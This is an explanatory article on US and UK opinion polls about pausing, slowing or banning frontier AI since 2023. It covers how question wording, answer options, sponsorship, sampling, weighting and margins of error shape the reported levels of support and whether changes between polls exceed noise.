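# Public Support for Pausing or Slowing Frontier AI: US and UK Polls since 2023

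## What do these polls ask, who runs them, and when did they start?

Polls on pausing or slowing artificial intelligence (AI) ask a sample of adults whether companies should keep developing it at the current speed, slow down, or stop some of the work. They became common in the United States and Britain in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, has 45 entries going back several years. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), also by AI Impacts, counts about 28 surveys released that year by September.

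Older surveys asked different questions. In June 2018, the survey firm YouGov polled 2,000 American adults for GovAI (2019), a research centre then based at Oxford. The poll asked whether they supported or opposed developing AI, but not how fast it should be developed. 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with those that developers are building to surpass them. The UK government used a similar definition for the AI safety summit it hosted in 2023, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on the date, a system at the frontier during one year's poll may be well behind it by the next year's.

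Superintelligence is AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Pollsters tend to avoid the word and write "smarter than humans" or "superhuman AI" instead.

### The events behind the questions

Pollsters often take their wording from public appeals in the news. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, is dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. More than 1,100 people, including Elon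 Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March. The proposal was narrower than its reputation suggests, as the signatories expressly ruled out "a pause on AI development in general".

Two months later, the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that read in part, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. Several pollsters have since asked the public about the statement, but it contains no request to slow or stop AI development, so people can agree with it without wanting either.

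On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second appeal, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Bloomberg headlined its report *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). But one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal in a comment quoted by Hardin as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The distinction matters for the polls because some pollsters ask about a permanent prohibition and others about a conditional one, and journalists call both a ban.

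In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes this from a pause, writing that pacing does not mean halting model training. He adds that pausing or slowing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

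Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk said that they shared Amodei's concerns. President Trump responded the next day. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as blaming "negative forces" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium, saying that China would overtake the United States. Within the industry, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Americans polled about slowing AI since then have known, or could have known, which side the president is on.

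### Five kinds of question

The mildest questions measure general concern about AI and don't mention any policy. In July 2023, for example, the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters how they felt about AI, and 62% were concerned, 21% excited and 16% neutral.

Some polls go slightly further and ask whether AI is moving too fast. The latest figures come from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In its poll, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The question covers only the current pace, so respondents can answer "too fast" without wanting anyone to intervene.

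In questions about a slowdown, the proposed change is for development to continue at a lower speed. The British consultancy Public First asked Americans about this on 19 March 2023, days before the open letter became news. It found that 33% favoured slowing AI development, 39% favoured continuing at around the same pace and 11% favoured accelerating.

A pause is a temporary stop to some kinds of AI development, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. YouGov asked about the six-month pause the letter called for in a poll of more than 20,000 Americans dated 3 April 2023. Other pollsters have asked about a pause "until safety is proven", which could last six months or forever.

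The strongest proposal is a legal ban on building superintelligence, which would still let companies build every other kind of AI. A ban on AI in general is far less popular. When Public First asked about "banning new research into AI" in the same March 2023 survey, 24% thought it was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

Not everyone who wants AI slowed supports a pause, and some do not describe themselves as concerned. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI, but only 49% supported "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research, with 25% opposed. At least 23% therefore wanted a slowdown but did not back the pause. Only 62% called themselves concerned, so at least 10% wanted AI slowed without choosing "concerned" to describe their feelings.

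Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a wider gap of this sort in April 2023. About 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and about 70% thought a federal agency should regulate it. At least about 42% must therefore have held both views. Many people will support caution about something that worries them little, so a rise in concern does not necessarily mean a rise in support for a pause, or vice versa.

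The Future of Life Institute's poll, published alongside its 2025 appeal, asked one sample of 2,000 adults about several of these proposals. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. It also reports a figure of 64% on superhuman AI, which combines two answers. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report from Bryson Gillette, the firm that carried out the poll, shows that 30% would never allow superhuman AI. The rest of the 64%, about a third of the sample, would allow it once someone had shown it to be safe and controllable.

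Respondents could also support as many approaches to development as they liked, including conflicting ones. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. A forced-choice question, which makes people choose between alternatives, prevents this, and the two formats can produce quite different results from the same public.

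### Who asks, and who pays

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists academics, polling firms, consultancies, think tanks, campaign groups and governments among those who survey opinion on AI. Three groups matter most for questions about slowing or stopping AI.

Established pollsters and academic centres ask most of the questions about concern over AI and the speed of its development. YouGov, a commercial firm founded in Britain, polls for news outlets such as *The Economist* and for other paying clients. Ipsos, a French market research company, does similar work. The Pew Research Center in Washington conducts its own surveys and takes no position on policy. Gallup and AP-NORC publish regular national surveys that cover AI among many other subjects.

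Research groups particularly interested in AI ask more pointed questions. Rethink Priorities designed its April 2023 survey to replicate and extend a YouGov poll on the proposed six-month pause. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to animals and machines, runs a survey of Americans called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The institute says the survey provides "clear evidence" of public support for slowing AI.

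Advocacy groups mostly commission polls from others. The AI Policy Institute argues for caution in AI development. The Future of Life Institute organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and has paid for polling in Britain. Commissioned polls are still real polls, and YouGov's interviewing for the AI Policy Institute drew on the same kind of panel as its work for *The Economist*. Sponsors influence polls through the choice and wording of questions, and can also choose which results to publish. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities and the progressive think tank Data for Progress may have agendas, and that whether they release a survey may depend on its results. If groups withhold disappointing polls, the published ones will lean towards the groups' views even when every question is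 fair.

### How pollsters draw and weight a sample

Each pollster questions one or two thousand people to estimate the views of about 260 million American adults. How well those people represent the rest depends mainly on how they were recruited. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pew, Gallup and NORC keep standing panels of this kind. They pick home addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite the people there to join, so nobody can volunteer. They then send surveys to the members.

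People sign up for an opt-in panel themselves, often for small rewards, and the polling firm selects from these volunteers a group that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. YouGov uses opt-in panels, while Ipsos uses both opt-in and randomly recruited panels. GovAI's 2018 survey drew 2,387 responses, from which YouGov kept the 2,000 that best matched the American adult population.

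Opt-in samples are faster and much cheaper than probability samples, and most studies in the field use them. Dreksler and colleagues looked at sampling in 112 studies of opinion on AI, most of them academic, from a database that ends in 2023. Only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% recruited online and used quotas or weights to make the sample more representative, and 43% recruited online without either.

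Pollsters weight answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but only 46% of a poll's respondents. The pollster gives each woman's answer a weight of 51/46, or about 1.11, and each man's a weight of 49/54, or about 0.91. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men support a pause, overall support is 59.2% before weighting and 60.2% after. Pollsters do this for many traits at once. Rethink Priorities used a related method called poststratification, which estimates opinion in each group and then averages the estimates according to each group's share of the population.

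Pollsters can weight only on what they know. If the volunteers on a panel are keener on technology than other people of the same age, sex and education, weighting on those three traits will not remove the difference. Probability panels have this problem too, because most of the people they invite never join, but their starting lists are not made up of people who like taking surveys online. A pollster's description of its method can obscure whether it used a probability sample. Bryson Gillette reached its respondents by text message and through a panel and calls all of them "randomly selected", but a random draw makes a probability sample only if the list behind it covers the whole population. The firm's stated margin of error, 2.2 points either way, accounts for chance but not for a skewed list.

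### Trend questions

A steady bias does less harm when the aim is to measure change. If a panel always overstates support by five points, the change from one year to the next can still be accurate, provided the pollster keeps the same method and wording. A trend question is one that a single pollster repeats unaltered so that its results can be compared over time. Public First repeated such a question in its surveys of Americans and reports that 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Comparing results from two pollsters who worded the question differently could not have shown whether opinion had changed.

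Few series of this kind exist. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running US tracker of attitudes to AI, although Pew and others had repeated single questions. Germany had a monthly survey of about 1,000 people from 2020 to 2024. British government bodies have run several trackers, and the Office for National Statistics was asking about AI every fortnight. Its questions cover people's use of AI, their ability to recognise it and its balance of risks and benefits, but not pausing it. Dreksler and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to funding, which is seldom reliable over the long term for such projects.

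Questions about pausing AI also become dated. In April 2023, well-known people were calling for a six-month pause. By 2025 campaigners had moved on to superintelligence, and a sponsor with a new campaign has little reason to pay for the old question. Even a pollster who kept the letter's terms would end up asking about something different, because "systems more powerful than GPT-4" had not been built in 2023, but by 2026 the phrase covered products that millions of people used every day.

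## How much does the wording change the answer?

In the first half of April 2023, three polls measured Americans' support for the open letter's six-month pause, with results ranging from 51% to 69%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in twelve days, so most of the spread must come from how the pollsters asked the question and how they found their respondents. This makes the three polls useful for measuring the effect of wording.

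### Three polls in twelve days

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In response, 69% supported the pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure. With a sample this large, sampling error should be less than one percentage point.

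After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov tested the wording in a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, on 7–11 April. It assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions of the question:

- The bare version asked about the pause without mentioning the letter or any arguments. 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it.
- The original version repeated the wording of 3 April. 61% supported the pause and 19% opposed it.
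- The balanced version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". 60% supported the pause and 20% opposed it.

AI Impacts lists the bare version at 58% to 23%, a difference that may be due to rounding.

Because YouGov assigned the versions at random, any difference between the three groups' answers should come from either luck or the wording. But each group had only about 333 people, so luck alone could separate two results by about seven points. The bare and original versions differed by four points, well within that range. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". That is a fair summary of the best estimate, but the data are also consistent with an effect of up to about 11 points.

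Support under the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a week later, a drop that wording cannot explain. The smaller sample explains some of it, and the follow-up covered only citizens, not all adults. YouGov had also moved the question. In the first poll, it came straight after one about whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In the follow-up, it came after a series on human extinction, in which respondents considered AI alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics and six other threats. Support fell even though talk of extinction might make a pause more attractive. Perhaps AI seemed less pressing next to nuclear weapons, which concerned 66% of respondents, compared with 46% for AI. The first poll's 69% is 12 points above the bare version's 57%, but attributing that whole gap to the technology leaders overstates their estimated effect threefold.

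Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults on 14 April through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They had changed YouGov's question to say that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and had added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". They suggest that this more neutral framing may explain the lower support.

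Wording may explain the gap between the YouGov and Rethink Priorities results, but nobody randomly assigned people to one poll or the other. The two organisations also used different panels and statistical adjustments, and only Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer. Such differences can change the results considerably even when the wording barely changes. For example, Elsey and Moss found about 70% support for regulation by a federal agency, while Monmouth University found 55% when it asked almost the same question by telephone in January.

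### Endorsements and arguments

An endorsement cue is a mention, within the question, of people who back the proposal. Respondents who know little about the subject may reasonably treat the support of 1,000 technology leaders as evidence that the proposal is sensible. They may also take it as a hint about the answer the pollster wants, which survey researchers call a demand effect. Elsey and Moss left out the number of signatories to reduce this effect. They also warn that the topic is complicated and probably new to most respondents, so some answers may be "pseudo-opinions" that people form only because someone asked.

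YouGov's test cannot separate the effect of citing the leaders from the effect of their argument, because the original wording included both. It also did not name anyone who opposed the pause. Polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 provide better evidence on these points. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and let the state sue them over violations. It was not a pause, but supporters and opponents both polled Californians on it within a few months and published their questions.

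*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* surveyed 1,018 likely voters in September 2024. The director of the AI Policy Institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. After reading a description of the bill and arguments from both sides, 62% supported it and 25% opposed it. When the poll also named prominent people and groups on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk in favour and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The lead fell from 37 points to 15 among the same respondents. Part of the fall may have occurred because respondents were choosing between two camps instead of judging a bill, but it suggests that naming supporters and opponents can make a proposal look more contested than presenting arguments alone.

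The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised a very different result. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reports that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Respondents read in the question that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question included no argument for the bill. Just before the question, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

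The American Prospect reports that an AI Policy Institute poll found 65% support in the same month, 37 points more than the Chamber's. The institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, presented arguments for and against the bill. Respondents read about the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about the worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most, and 59% supported the bill. The wording agreed with Ball produced 62% support, close to the institute's results and far above the Chamber's.

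YouGov's sentence about critics made almost no difference, but the Chamber's wording seems to have had a very large effect. The most likely reason is that YouGov only added an opinion about the proposal, while the Chamber changed the proposal that respondents thought they were judging. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Few people would call those developers small startups. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

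### Statements to agree or disagree with

Some pollsters ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. People tend to agree whatever the statement says, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought than objecting. This tendency, called acquiescence or agreement bias, is a known problem in research on false beliefs. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports that studies in that field often ask people whether they agree with a false claim. The usual alternatives also have faults. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a scale from "Completely" to "Not at All" that has four positive answers and only one negative.

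One way to measure the bias is to ask people about a statement and its opposite. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey did this in 2023 with 1,099 American adults, who rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support".

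Someone who gives the first statement a 6 should give its opposite a 2, so without a bias towards agreeing, the two averages should add up to about 8. They add up to 8.30. If the bias raised both averages equally, it added 0.15 to each, and the corrected average for supporting regulation is 4.75. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the bias accounts for about a sixth of the apparent lean towards slowing AI. Its true share could be higher, because people without a view may have disagreed with both statements, which would lower the total and hide some of the bias. We can't calculate from these averages how many percentage points the bias adds to the share who agree.

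People's tendency to agree with statements doesn't always give an agree/disagree question more support than a choice between two options. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll of voters, which is in AI Impacts' list, 62% agreed that it "would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed", while 72% chose slowing AI down over developing it more quickly. The agree/disagree question presumably got less support because stopping AI is a stronger proposal than slowing it. The tendency to agree also cannot explain the April results on the pause, because YouGov asked people whether they supported or opposed it.

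### "Not sure" and other ways out

Pollsters also influence results through the answers they offer. According to the Pew Research Center's guide to writing survey questions, results can depend on which options pollsters offer, how many there are, their order and how each is described. The effect can be strong when people give numerical answers about AI. Public First gave respondents six options for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%, the third-lowest option. When Rethink Priorities asked about the probability of extinction by 2100, the median was 15%.

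For a pause, the main issue is what happens to people who don't take a side. A poll that offers "not sure" or "neutral" will usually show less support, and less opposition, than one that leaves those answers out. A simple way to compare such polls is to leave out everyone who took no side and recalculate:

support among those taking a side = support ÷ (support + opposition)

On 3 April, YouGov found 69% in favour and 13% against, so 84% of those who gave an opinion were in favour (69 ÷ 82). The table gives the same calculation for each version of the question.

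| Poll and wording, April 2023 | Support | Oppose | No side taken | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, original | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, original | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, balanced | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, bare | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

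The calculation assumes, with little reason, that people who took no side would split like everyone else if they had to choose. They may know or care less about AI, and some may be reluctant to oppose a proposal that sounds cautious. If the undecided 18% on 3 April had split evenly, support would have been 78%, not 84%. If every undecided person in the Rethink Priorities poll had opposed the pause, support would still have led by 51% to 49%, which is too close to call. Most of them had chosen "neutral", which can be a considered view, but the calculation treats them as though they had not answered.

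The treatment of undecided people does not explain the differences among the April results, since support varied by 18 points before the recalculation and 17 after it. The gap between Rethink Priorities and the others comes as much from higher opposition in its poll as from its extra neutral answer.

Measured support for a slowdown depends partly on whether people can choose the current pace. Public First, which offered that option, found 33% support in March 2023. The AI Policy Institute, which offered only slower or faster, found 72% in July. Among people who chose either slower or faster, 75% chose slower in Public First's poll and 86% in the institute's, which narrows the gap from 39 points to 11. The remaining gap could reflect the four months between the polls, or the fact that the institute questioned only voters.

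The alternative matters just as much in a forced choice. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards.

### Do advocacy groups find more support?

Campaigners have an interest in high numbers, but their polls on pausing AI don't show more support than other pollsters' on similar questions, which suggests that their results aren't inflated. The AI Policy Institute, for example, openly describes its mission as telling politicians how Americans feel about AI and pressing them to act. In its July 2023 poll, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause", less than in any of the April polls, though the words "legally enforced" probably put some people off.

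Two polls from 2025 give a similar result. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found 64% support for an immediate pause. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from the survey firm Verasight, found 67% support for a pause until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight's question included an endorsement cue, "some experts have proposed", which made it more leading than the question from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

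Advocates' polls found far more support for a slowdown than other polls did, mainly because of the answer options they offered. On the California bill, the groups that commissioned polls on each side got the result they wanted. A poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support, which The American Prospect contrasts with 28% in the Chamber's poll. The wording of the Chamber's question, which is public in full, explains much of that gap.

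These comparisons are few, and they leave out any unpublished polls. They also don't account for the advantage a sponsor gets from choosing which of its genuine results to headline. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 82% of voters said "we should go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments, far more than backed the legally enforced pause.

Critics have made the same complaint about other polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticizes a survey by Blue Rose Research, which tested messages for the Democratic Party. It objects that the pollsters led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). It also objects that respondents had to choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and helping the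 companies at the expense of jobs, with no option for people who think both could gain. ITIF has its own position to defend and dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, but its point about the missing option is sound.

The sponsors' best reply is that more people support their position than oppose it, however they word the question. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute tested eight questions about federal oversight of AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The same defence works for the pause in 2023. In all five April results, more than twice as many people supported it as opposed it, and the institute's less popular version, a legally enforced pause, still had almost twice as many supporters as opponents.

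This is good evidence that more Americans favoured a pause than opposed one. It is weaker evidence for a majority, because the lowest April estimate was 51%, with a margin of error of at least two points. The questions also didn't test every serious objection. The critics described in YouGov's question mentioned lost benefits but not competition with China, which the Speaker of the House used as an argument against a moratorium in 2026. The Chamber's poll shows that a sufficiently hostile question can produce more opposition than support.

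### The wording effect in points

For questions about a pause, the best estimate of the effect of wording alone is about four points, from YouGov's randomised test. Asking the same question in a different questionnaire, with a different sample, changed the result by eight points. Differences in wording and method together produced an 18-point spread across all the April polls. Changing the answer options can have a larger effect, around 40 points in the most extreme cases.

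The 18-point spread between the two April 2023 polls is the most useful yardstick for comparing different pollsters in different years. Verasight's 67% in 2025 is 16 points above Rethink Priorities' April 2023 estimate of 51%, but two points below the 69% in YouGov's first poll that month. Support for a pause appears to have either risen sharply or slipped a little, depending on which poll is the starting point, and neither comparison can show which happened. Much smaller changes can be meaningful when the same question is repeated over time.

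## How big must a change be to exceed sampling noise?

When a pollster repeats a question word for word, the result usually changes even if nobody has changed their mind, because the second poll reaches different people. Two polls of about 1,000 Americans often have to differ by around six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This is larger than the margin of error printed with either poll, which applies to a single result, not the difference between two.

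### The margin for a single poll

Imagine that exactly half of American adults support a pause. A pollster who questions 1,007 of them at random will rarely find exactly half in favour. If she ran the poll again and again, the results would cluster around 50%, and about 95 in 100 would fall within this distance of it:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of respondents. The part after 1.96 is the standard error, which measures how much results vary between samples. With p at 0.5 and n at 1,007, the standard error is 0.0158, so the margin is 3.1 percentage points.

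Pollsters usually publish the margin of error for a result of 50%, where it is largest. With 1,007 respondents, the margin for a result of 20% would be 2.5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many respondents. A country's population hardly matters, so 1,007 respondents give about the same precision in Britain as in the United States.

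### What weighting costs

The formula assumes a simple random sample in which everyone's answer counts equally, but weighting breaks that assumption. If a few respondents count for much more than the rest, their answers can move the result, making the poll as imprecise as a smaller one. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance, the square of the standard error.

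In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample size of about 540, which means the poll was only as precise as a simple random sample of about 540 people.

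CBS News (2026) publishes the details behind one of its margins. YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for the broadcaster in May 2026 and gave them weights from 0.1 to 5.0, so one person's answer could count 50 times as much as another's. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A standard approximation turns these figures into a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of weights ÷ mean weight)²

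This gives a design effect of 1.64, which raises the margin from 2.2 points to about 2.8, close to the 2.7 that CBS News reports. If a sample's only fault is that women make up 46% of it instead of 51%, correcting that produces a design effect of just 1.01. The design effect is larger when a pollster has to correct several large imbalances at once.

Design effects differ widely among the pollsters who ask about AI. Ipsos (2026) reports a design effect of only 1.06 for its July 2026 Reuters poll, presumably low because its respondents already resembled the population on the traits it weights. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reports 1.67 in *AI W38 Topline* (2026). The margins of error in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both imply about 1.8.

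### Comparing two polls

Chance errors in two separate polls are independent, so their variances add up. The margin for the difference is therefore:

margin for a difference = √(first margin² + second margin²)

For two polls with margins of error of 4.2 points each, the margin of error on the change between them is 5.9 points. People often compare the change with the margin of just one poll, which is too lenient because two such polls would differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in six even if opinion stayed the same. Some people instead check whether the two polls' ranges overlap, which is too strict because the ranges overlap until the results are 8.4 points apart.

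A real change of six points can still escape notice. If support truly rose by that much, about half of all pairs of polls would show a smaller rise and fail the test. For the polls to detect a change four times in five, it must be larger:

detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

Including the 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a true change to 80%. The standard error of the difference here is about 3.0 points, so the true change must be about 8.5 points to have that chance of being detected.

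Smaller changes usually go undetected. A true rise of three points would pass the test about one time in six, and when it did, the polls would overstate it as about six points or more. To detect a three-point change four times in five, polls with this design effect would need about 8,000 respondents each. Finding "no significant change" between two ordinary polls is therefore weak evidence that opinion held steady.

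The table applies these formulas to six polls, assuming that the pollster repeats each one with the same sample size and design.

| Poll | Respondents | Margin | Design effect | Effective sample | Gap needed between two polls | True change detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.7 | 1.6 | 1,320 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, July 2026 | 1,248 | ±2.9 | 1.06 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
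| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.5 | 1.67 | 790 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,122 | ±3.9 | 1.8 | 630 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 | ±4.1 | 1.8 | 570 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 540 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Only some recent changes exceed sampling noise. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who think AI will do more to hurt society than help it rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. That eight-point rise is more than the 5.8 points needed, if the 2025 poll had a similar margin of error. In February and March 2026, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). By June and July the figure was 39%. That three-point fall is less than the 4.9 points needed.

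Changes within subgroups must be larger to exceed sampling noise because fewer people are polled. Between May and July 2026, the share of Republicans who saw AI's impact as negative fell from 32% to 28% in Ipsos polls with about 400 Republicans each. The margins of error were 5.0 and 5.1 points, which gives the difference a margin of about seven points, so the four-point drop could be noise. The AI Policy Institute's smallest subgroups had roughly 200 people. If they had the same design effect as the full sample, each would have a margin of about nine points, and a change between two polls would have to exceed 13 points.

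### A three-point rise in September 2026

Since March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans to describe the impact AI "is having on society today". Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that 39% called it negative in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest figure in the series. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points.

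Ipsos completed three polls for Reuters in August, and Lange does not specify which one produced the 36%. Ipsos interviewed 1,166 adults for the mid-month poll, and its *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026) covers a poll of 1,167 adults at the end of the month. Each had a margin of error of 2.9 points. If the 36% came from either poll, the margin for the difference is √(3.0² + 2.9²), or 4.2 points. For the third poll, which ended on 3 August, Ipsos interviewed 4,505 people and reported a margin of 1.5 points, which would reduce the margin for the difference to 3.4 points. The three-point rise is within sampling noise in all three cases.

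With the larger sample, however, the three-point rise comes close to the margin of error. The published margins apply to results of 50%. For results in the high thirties, the margin for the difference shrinks to about 3.9 points with the smaller sample and 3.1 with the larger. Ipsos also rounds to whole numbers, so the actual rise could have been between two and four points. With one of the smaller August polls, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points in either direction about one time in seven.

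A long run of rises can be convincing evidence of change even when each rise is small enough to be sampling noise. If opinion is flat and the polls are of similar size, every order of results is equally likely, so three polls will come out in rising order one time in six, four polls one time in 24, and seven polls one time in 5,040. If support had risen steadily across seven monthly polls from March to September, that would therefore have been very strong evidence of change.

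The negative share fell from 35% in May to 34% in July, then rose to 36% and 39% in the next two results, so it did not climb continuously. The last three results would be in rising order one time in six even if opinion had not changed. The latest result being the highest since March is not strong evidence of a change either, because the latest of seven polls would be the highest one time in seven if opinion were flat.

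The five-point rise from July to September exceeds the 4.2-point margin of error for the difference between those two polls. But July was the lowest of the four results and September the highest, and comparing the extremes requires a larger margin. The highest and lowest of four polls this size would differ by about five points or more one time in 20 even if opinion hadn't changed. Negative views probably grew over the summer, but the evidence is borderline.

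In another Ipsos series, approval of US military strikes on Iran varied between 33% and 38% across the 12 polls from mid-March to late July 2026, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula predicts about 1.4 points for a typical sample in the series, so chance can account for nearly all the movement. In July, approval fell from 37% to 33% in two weeks. That change was larger than the September rise in negative views of AI, but still just within the margin of error for a difference between two polls.

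In the September poll, 55% considered slowing AI a good thing. By the same arithmetic, the figure in a repeat poll with a similar sample would have to be about 60% to show that support had risen.

### Who doesn't answer, and who answers carelessly

CBS News warns that its margin of error does not reflect "non-sampling errors", such as bias in who joins a panel or responds to a survey. Survey researchers call the full gap between a poll's result and the truth "total survey error", which includes chance, people the poll missed, misunderstood questions and careless answers. The total error of US polls on slowing AI is hard to measure because, unlike pre-election polls, they can't be checked against the result of a vote.

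Nonresponse is a problem even for pollsters who recruit at random. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%, which takes into account people who declined to join the panel as well as members who skipped the survey. The resulting bias depends on how much the people who answer differ from the rest:

nonresponse bias = share not responding × (support among respondents − support among nonrespondents)

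If support were five points higher among respondents than among nonrespondents, even after weighting, the poll would overstate support by 0.926 × 5, or 4.6 points. Questioning ten times as many people would not reduce this error.

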